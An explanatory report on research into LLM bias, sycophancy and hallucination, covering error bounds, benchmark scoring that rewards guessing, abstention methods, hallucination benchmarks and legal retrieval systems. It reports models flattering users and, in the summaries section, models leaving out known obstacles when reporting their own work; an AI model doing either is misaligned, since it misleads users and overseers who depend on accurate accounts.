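Some of a model's measured preference for its own answers comes from failing to recognise mistakes rather than from favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer, and it might approve the same answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing models of similar ability. Measured self-preference fell by about 99% on mathematics problems and 83% on translation, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference on a general knowledge exam.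 *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) suggests another explanation, that models favour text written by any model and don't detectably favour their own.

The prompt can change which product a model favours. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested how models rated job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. According to Tech Trenches, the models favoured options connected with their own company, but when researchers told a model that it was a competitor's product, it favoured that competitor instead. A fixed preference for its own writing style can't explain that result.

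### What training has and hasn't removed

GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white applicants is not inherent in LLMs, since later models trained on human text don't show it in the same test. But many of them favour Black applicants or women instead, so training can evidently change the direction of a bias without removing it. Gao and colleagues consider these preferences unfair too.

Bias also tends to return in new models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five companies to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test three times over 13 months. When companies replaced a model, its successor had the same bias, but its size and form differed significantly. Even a model with an unchanged name had a different pattern of bias a year later. This supports the view that bias persists, but also shows that its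 strength can change.

Sycophancy may be harder to remove than social biases because users like it. In Queen and Zou's retests, social biases weakened while flattery and self-preference grew. *One Bias After Another* tried to reduce sycophancy in reward models by suppressing the internal signal associated with agreement. This often helped, but on one set of mathematics questions it raised the rate at which a reward model gave in to the user from 76% to 89%.

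None of these studies shows that bias can't fall below a certain level. The critics are right that bias is widespread and often returns, but the claim that it is inherent remains unproven.

### Why a reviewer can miss it

Suppose a model screens 500 men and 500 women, and its only mistakes are rejecting 40 good applicants. Its accuracy is 96% whether those 40 are 20 men and 20 women or five men and 35 women, so measuring overall accuracy won't reveal the difference.

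Reading the decisions one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer sees each applicant under only one name and can't know what the model would have decided under another. GPT-3.5-turbo treated 94% of the pairs identically, and in the rest, either answer might have been defensible for a borderline applicant. At GPT-3.5-turbo's rates, a company would need to test roughly 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. It would have to run this test before deployment and again whenever the model changed.

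Removing demographic details reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. Rozado found that the preference for women shrank but persisted when he removed the field that stated each candidate's gender, probably because the names still revealed it. A dialect or an address can also reveal demographic details.

Sycophancy is hard to notice for a different reason, which is that the answer matches what the user already believes. If a lawyer asks, "The notice period is 30 days, isn't it?" and the model agrees, the lawyer may see little reason to open the lease. The lawyer could ask again in a new conversation without suggesting a number, and see whether the answer is still 30.

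## Why do models hallucinate, and must they?

A model can also give a wrong answer when the user hasn't suggested one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Some false answers repeat falsehoods in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training data were true, and that later training leaves many of these errors in place because most tests reward guessing. Other researchers claim to have proved that no LLM can ever avoid hallucination.

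### Generating is at least as hard as recognising

Someone who writes only true sentences must in effect be able to tell them from false ones. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to bound a base model's error rate.

They start with a set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Then they imagine a quiz. Half of its items come from the same source as the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. To see how a model would do, they look at the probability it gives each text and count this as a vote for "valid" if it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is

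error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a narrow sense. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that the model classifies as valid and the share of the training source that it classifies as valid.

The proof treats the two kinds of quiz mistake separately. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The same text appears in the quiz with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half the items. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the quiz error rate.

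The model can also misclassify valid texts as errors. It gives each of these texts a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. But if δ is small, all the texts the model classifies as errors must together get about as much probability as they have in the training source. The rest of that probability must go to texts that really are errors.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Of these, 364 are wrong. Since 1/365 is below 1/364, the model classifies every date as an error and so gets the valid half of the quiz wrong. Its quiz error rate is 50%, and δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model would actually give a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

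The bound assumes perfect training data, and real data would probably make the error rate higher. The other conditions matter more. Wrong answers must far outnumber right ones. On a yes-or-no question, the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is 1 and this bound is useless, although Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple choice.

δ must also be small. They argue that pretraining makes it small, because otherwise simply scaling the probabilities of one group of texts up or down would reduce the training penalty. They also point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. The bound therefore applies to base models, and later training can in principle escape it.

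### Facts that appear only once

We can't tell from the bound which errors to expect. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out Ada Brook's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it sees.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) first linked hallucinations about such arbitrary facts to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The 2025 paper extends this result to models that answer questions and may abstain. If the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. A base model should then be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions from the same source.

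The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 are the only one of their species on the list, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear once indicates how often a question will concern a birthday that doesn't appear at all. The model can only guess these, and nearly every guess will be wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the 200 people mentioned once, so the errors need not concern them.

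"About 20%" hides some correction terms. With at least 99% probability, the theorem gives

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%. With 100 million examples, the guaranteed minimum is 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

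*Innovation* (2026), which builds on the 2023 paper, points out that the earlier paper uses "fact" to mean any statement that the source of the training documents can produce, whether or not it is true. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the analyst decide which texts are errors.

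Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version in Nature, that the singleton rate doesn't explain every hallucination. It is consistent with models rarely getting capital cities wrong, since capitals appear many times in the data. But models used to invent references often, which a low singleton rate doesn't explain, because books and articles also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's references.

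Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. Their simplest example of an unsuitable model is a program that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both end in "out of", so the program has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it will be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. A model that uses the whole sentence would help, but more data wouldn't.

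According to the Nature version, later experiments largely support the link between singletons and hallucination. Outsiders can't calculate the singleton rate for a commercial model without its training data, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why models are prone to errors on obscure facts than for predicting how often a product will be wrong.

### How grading rewards a guess

Developers can often reduce these errors with later training. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to how the field grades its models.

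Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 60% chance of being correct scores 0.6 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct scores higher on average than abstaining.

A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better only if p is above L/(1 + L). For a model that is 60% sure, the results are:

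| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

In the third row, for example, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

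They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. If each error lost a point, GPT-5-mini would be far ahead, but both scores would be negative, and a model that never answered would beat them. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right than o4-mini, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly.

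A developer who wants a high accuracy score may therefore reject a technique that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested one such technique on four models from different companies. They asked each question twice and had the model abstain if its two answers disagreed. For xAI's Grok 4, accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. With a one-point penalty for errors, its score rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

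They propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, their technique improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of zero, this is partly by design, because they replaced the abstention step with one that picked the better of the two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the technique, because the models answered too often even when the prompt stated the penalty.

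Anyone can confirm that the incentive exists by reading the benchmarks' rules, but how much hallucination it causes is less certain. The experiment shows which technique a developer would choose under each scoring rule, but it did not involve training the same model under two rules and comparing the results. Three of the four authors are current or former employees of OpenAI, which sells models and so has an interest in attributing hallucination to benchmarks used by the whole field.

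### Putting the payoffs in the prompt

Customers who can't retrain a commercial model can still change their prompts. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling models how answers are scored makes them abstain at the right times. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering scores better on average than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, which means p is above 70%. The prompt also asked the model to state its confidence and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

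A model can reduce its errors just by refusing more questions, so the researchers ran the test in two stages. The model first answered or abstained. If it abstained, they made it guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one.

They used PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, all of them with known answers. These were the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Prompt | Questions answered | Wrong, among those answered | Correct answers kept |
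|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |

Switching from the plain prompt to I-CALM removed about 317 wrong answers and about 89 right ones per 1,000 questions, which is worthwhile if errors have serious consequences. Simply telling the model it could abstain produced the lowest error rate, but the model then declined to answer more than half of the questions it could have answered correctly. A small Llama model given the same permission answered only 0.2% of the questions.

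Even with I-CALM, more than a third of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. A model that judged its chances accurately and followed the payoffs would answer only when it was more than 70% likely to be right, so fewer than 30% of its answers would be wrong. GPT-5 mini either overestimated its chances or didn't follow the payoffs.

Zong and colleagues also got slightly better results on this model with a simpler method. They ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and kept the top 56.4%, of which 32.3% were wrong. On the other two models and on average, I-CALM was better at choosing when to abstain. Payoffs in a prompt can change how often a model abstains, but they don't give it the accurate self-assessment that the grading argument depends on.

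### Changing the parts that decide whether to answer

Some models compute a useful signal that a question has no answer, but still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The unanswerable questions included some about a passage that didn't contain the answer.

For the first token of each response, the researchers took the model's highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted its highest score among tokens that begin something like "I don't know". A positive margin means that the model favors answering. In about 98% of cases, the margin matched whether the model went on to answer. When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average, so the models' scores partly reflected which questions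 they could answer. But the margin was often still positive for unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to every attention head and every block of neurons. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while applying pressure first to open all the gates and then to close them. They counted a part as responsible if its gate resisted the pressure, and only 5.2% of parts in the median model met that test. The parts that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the result.

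The researchers then amplified each group by up to three times:

| Change to the model | Unanswerable questions it answered | Answerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger abstaining parts | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Stronger answering parts | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the parts of the model that make it decline to answer cut false answers by about a third, but the model also declined more questions it could have answered. Amplifying these parts a thousand times still didn't eliminate false answers.

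Reading the circuit's activity worked better than forcing the circuit. A small separate network that read the activity of these parts decided correctly 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin. It also reduced wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore already contained much of the information needed for a better decision.

The labels "answering" and "abstaining" are probably too simple. When the researchers removed the answering parts, models became more likely to answer, because those parts also help to separate the two kinds of question. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that have a right one, such as when Kalai's birthday is. A signal that a passage lacks the answer may not help when a model misremembers a date.

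### The proof that every model must err

The claim that hallucination is unavoidable usually rests on *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper avoids the difficulty of defining truth by working in a formal world, where a function f gives the one correct output for every input. It defines an LLM as any program that always finishes and produces an output. An LLM hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

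The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one direction and all the questions in the other. Then choose the correct answer to the first question so that the first model gets it wrong, the correct answer to the second so that the second model gets it wrong, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

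| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Each model on the list gets at least one question wrong, the one whose number matches the model's own. The list includes every model at every stage of training, so more training doesn't prevent such errors.

If answers can be any text, the correct answer to question n can be one that none of the first n models gives. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every model on the list makes infinitely many errors. Xu and colleagues also apply the argument to any single model by treating it as a list of one.

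The proof is valid, but it constructs the correct answers from the models' own outputs, so it shows that for every model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model gets wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that real LLMs must hallucinate too, because the proof's formal world is part of the real one. That conclusion holds for models used to solve every possible problem, but it doesn't imply that a given model must fail on the questions a law firm asks about leases.

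The proof applies to any program required to answer every question, including a search engine or a pocket calculator, and not just to neural networks. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that LLMs need outside help, such as retrieval or human intervention. But an LLM combined with a retrieval program is still a program, so the proof applies to it too.

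### How rare can errors be?

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still very rarely give a user a wrong answer. Suppose the first question on an endless list makes up half of all the questions people ask, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user gets a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

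Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility theorem and strengthen it, showing that there is a single set of correct answers on which every possible model makes errors. They also prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long users' inputs are, the probability of an error can be made as close to zero as anyone likes. They argue that if a real model errs often, the diagonal argument can't explain it, and the cause must be the model's data or its algorithm.

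The guarantee from Suzuki and colleagues may require an enormous amount of training data. They assume nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so the data presumably must cover nearly everything users will ask. This fits the singleton argument, because facts that appear once become rarer as coverage improves. The guarantee also depends on future questions resembling past ones. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) disputes that condition and argues that errors become unavoidable again if it fails.

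Abstention is another way to avoid hallucination. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per input, so "I don't know" normally counts as an error, though most users wouldn't consider it one. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise claims that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

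### Between "never" and "solved"

Xu and colleagues prove that if an LLM must give the one correct output to every input, then for every LLM there is a computable set of correct answers on which it makes infinitely many errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model trained on a large, error-free sample will get arbitrary facts wrong at least about as often as the singleton rate.

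Neither theorem supports the popular claim, which Suzuki and colleagues trace to a news article, that hallucinations "can't be stopped". A model can abstain, and its errors may fall almost entirely on questions that nobody asks. The theorems are an even weaker reason to tolerate faithfulness errors. If a model is given a lease and misstates its notice period, a fact missing from the training data can't explain the error, because the notice period is in the lease.

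Nobody has proved that hallucination is solved, either. Kalai's database avoids all false statements only because it declines to answer almost every question. Suzuki and colleagues show that low error rates are possible with enough data, but not that any company has that much.

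## How often do current models hallucinate?

Testers calculate a model's error rate by dividing the number of false answers by a total, such as the number of questions asked or the number of answers given. Because testers use different totals, two published rates can be far apart even when the model made the same mistakes.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% in November 2026. This doesn't mean 11% of its answers were false.

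The test asks factual questions that models must answer from memory. A separate model then sorts the responses into four groups. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, illustrate the groups with a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. The company calculates three scores from these groups:

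- accuracy = correct / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstained)
- net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give a correct one, so it excludes every question the model got right.

Carbon's net score was 54. If c is the share of all questions it answered correctly and w is the share it answered wrongly, then

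c − w = 0.54

w = 0.11 × (1 − c)

Together these give 1.11c = 0.65, so Carbon answered about 58.6% of questions correctly (c) and about 4.6% incorrectly (w). It abstained or was partially correct on the other 37%. The 58.6% figure is consistent with the company's accuracy ranking, in which Claude models hold the top three places with 66% to 68%.

Carbon gave a false answer to 4.6% of the questions. Excluding partially correct answers, about 7% of the answers it gave were false. The figures 4.6%, 7% and 11% all accurately describe the same performance.

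Such figures are easy to misreport. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time". Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, so Voss may have confused the two. "Of the time" would be wrong for either model, because the rate excludes questions the model answered correctly.

Argon's lower rate doesn't make it the better model, because it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. This follows from its 4% hallucination rate and its net score, which can't be above 46 because it is outside the top three.

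### Why an accurate model can have a high rate

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first for accuracy on the original version of the test, with 57% at its highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, its hallucination rate was 85.53%, compared with 49.87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*. GPT-5.5 came third on the net score.

The same arithmetic shows what each model did with all the questions. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

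| Model and test version | Correct | Wrong | Partially correct or abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong, among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, v1 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, v1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |

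GPT-5.5 answered slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it attempted about 94% of them, including most of those it couldn't answer correctly. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank it first, which is the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Its 86% hallucination rate makes its performance sound worse than it was, because that rate excludes the questions it answered correctly. It gave false answers to 37% of all the questions.

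Claude Opus 4.7 had a much lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but when they did answer, the two models were about equally likely to mislead the user. Opus abstained more often and got fewer questions right.

A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves, if the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If further training enables it to answer 20 of the abstained questions correctly, it gets 70 right and still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10/30, or 33%.

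A model can also have a fairly low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. When the test launched in 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, although it answered 16% of the questions correctly. That means it gave false answers to about 22% of all the questions, more than it got right.

Anyone who plans to act on the answers a model gives should look at the share of those answers that are wrong. The hallucination rate is more useful for judging whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't have the correct answer, and it should be read alongside the accuracy score.

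### How hard are the questions?

The original AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. A model that gets 37% of these questions wrong would make far fewer errors on easier ones, such as naming capital cities.

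The test may also make models look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. Its prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Most people don't include these instructions when they ask a chatbot a question, so models may guess more often.

Models have improved a lot on the test since 2025. At its launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program would get by abstaining on every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Carbon's 54 is more impressive than the comparison suggests, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

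Memorisation probably doesn't explain the improvement. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average difference in scores between the two sets was 0.2 points.

The overall score hides differences between subjects. At launch, models from three developers led in the six fields, so a law firm that chose the model with the highest overall score might not have got the best one for law.

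### Conversations with and without web search

HalluHard tests conversations in which models can look things up. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany compiled 950 opening questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a model playing the user added two follow-up questions to each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives these hallucination rates:

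| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Claude did worse than GPT-5.2 without web search but better with it, so even the ranking of two models on the same test can depend on the set-up. Both models are from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

Web search prevented most false references but left many statements that the cited source didn't support. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave false references 38.6% of the time without search and 7% with it, while the rate of unsupported statements fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. UA.News reported that the newest models almost never invent references, but a real source may still not support what they write.

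Larger models hallucinated less, with a rate of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. Training for reasoning also lowered the rate in most cases, but reasoning for longer didn't always lower it further, because models then wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

### Summaries, invented concepts and legal work

A firm that gives a model its own documents needs to know about faithfulness errors, which a test of memory can't measure. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, gives models articles to summarise and checks whether each summary contains anything the article doesn't support. It publishes the share of summaries that are unfaithful and, separately, an "answer rate", which is the share of articles the model summarised.

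The answer rate matters because a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarise difficult articles. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 articles and 60 of its summaries contain unsupported claims, a rate of 6%. If it refuses the 200 hardest articles, which account for 40 of those errors, its rate falls to 20/800, or 2.5%, even though none of its summaries has improved.

A summary without hallucinations can still mislead by leaving something out. For example, every sentence in a summary of a lease may be true, but the summary may not mention that the landlord can end the lease early. Models also leave things out when they report on their own work. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found these two models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about.

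PhantomBench tests how models respond when a user asks about a concept that doesn't exist. If a tenant asks how the "doctrine of mirrored tenancy" affects their deposit, the model should reply that it knows of no such doctrine. A model that denied every concept would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of invented ones, so readers need to consider the result alongside the model's accuracy on real concepts.

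Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 comes closer to professional work. Artificial Analysis built it with Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, using 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each document the model writes against a list of criteria, and the test also compares the document with the source material. A document with a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every criterion.

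A client might apply a similar rule, since an otherwise excellent memo can do serious harm if it contains an invented contract term. But the score counts both making something up and missing an important point as failures, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Deciding which errors are "material" also takes some judgement, though a wrong notice period clearly is and a misspelt street name usually isn't.

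### Rates that developers report themselves

Developers also publish rates from their own tests, often in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. These are OpenAI's self-reported figures:

| Model | Self-reported rate | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | Claims that were incorrect |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.8% | Responses with at least one major error |
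| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | Hallucinations on an internal test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | Hallucinations on the same test |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 16.7% | Factual errors on internal tests |

OpenAI published the GPT-5.2 figures in its December 2025 system card, as reported in Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*. They show how much the measured error rate depends on whether a developer counts claims or whole responses. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with seven claims contains an error about 5.5% of the time. A memo with 40 claims contains one about 27% of the time, which is the more relevant rate for someone who will act on the whole memo.

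The same model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, hallucinated at a rate of 53.8% on HalluHard without web search. The two results are compatible because OpenAI used prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while HalluHard uses specialised questions on which models tend to fail. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a low figure, but the difference in questions could account for much of the gap.

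The published hallucination rates for Astra changed several times around its launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement from 3 September. Early copies listed a rate of 4.2% for Astra, and a copy from about three hours after the first listed 2%. By the following evening the figure was 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back to 12.2%.

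OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few percentage points with details such as the exact version of the model and the run. Noise of that size is a reasonable explanation for a score of 60%, but it is as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate. The announcement states that its scores are the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so customers who use a cheaper setting may see more errors.

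Outsiders can't easily judge which figure was better. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and leaves out the number of test items. A measured rate of 4.2% would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 6% if OpenAI used 500 items, or about 3.7% to 4.8% if it used 5,000.

The figure for GPT-6.1 Terra comes from *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026), which reports that it is down from 53.6% and that the model still fails on roughly one response in six at low reasoning effort. Terra does not necessarily hallucinate four times as often as Astra, since OpenAI may have used harder questions or a different definition of an error.

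Google says Carbon reduces unsupported claims by twice as much as Argon does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Without the starting rate, a customer can't work out how many unsupported claims remain. None of the 17 benchmarks in Google DeepMind's results table for Gemini 4 is a hallucination rate.

### The error rate on a user's own task

A firm can't use any of these tests to predict how often a model will be wrong about the firm's own leases. Carbon's 11% comes from expert questions answered from memory, whereas the firm would give the model the document. Vectara's test does supply documents, but they are articles, not leases. Harvey's tasks are real legal work, but they cover 24 areas of practice and may include few leases like the firm's. Firms also usually buy a finished product with its own search and instructions, which is why Stanford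 researchers tested legal products directly in 2024.

A model's error rate can change with the mix of cases it handles. Suppose a model misreads 1% of standard leases and 20% of unusual ones. A firm whose leases are 5% unusual would see an error rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. At a firm where 40% are unusual, the rate would be 8.6%, so a single published average can't be right for both firms.

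Customers' tests come closer to what a buyer needs, but their percentages also depend on what is counted. Google DeepMind quotes a customer, Kepler, that tested Gemini 4 on financial analysis and found that it matched the analysts' work on more than 99% of figures. That still allows up to four mismatches in a set of accounts with 500 figures. Google also chose which customers to quote.

An average can also hide inconsistency. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the leading model, from another company, scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). A model that answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of answering it correctly 100 times in a row. A firm that tries a model once on a lease and gets the right notice period has therefore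 learned little about how the model will do on the same check every day.

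## What can the techniques sold against hallucination guarantee?

If a firm's model reads a lease correctly one day and wrongly the next, the firm can buy software that gives the model documents, checks its answers or withholds doubtful ones. Some of these techniques come with guarantees, but the guarantees usually cover something narrower than whether the answer is true.

### Looking up an appeal deadline

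*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks, "Do I have 30 days to appeal?" One federal rule allows 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but the next allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so this person has 60.

A product that uses RAG first searches a collection that the vendor has split into passages. Keyword methods such as BM25 favour passages that share the question's rarer words. Embedding methods such as E5 convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and favour passages whose numbers are close to the question's, which usually means a similar subject. The software then puts the few best matches in the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

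This can go wrong in three ways:

- **The search fetches the wrong document.** The question mentions 30 days, so the 30-day rule may rank highest. Search scores measure resemblance, but the right rule depends on who the parties are.
- **The model misreads a real document.** It may receive both rules and still answer "30 days", or report the 30-day rule accurately and apply it to a case it doesn't cover.
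- **The right document is missing.** The collection may lack the 60-day rule or hold an old version. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal RAG tends to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, and that better similarity scores can't fix this.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured the combined effect. They tested eight systems on 317 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and a national civil code. These are the shares of answers with at least one unsupported claim for four of the systems:

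| Model and search method | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 30.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 20.1% | 9.5% |

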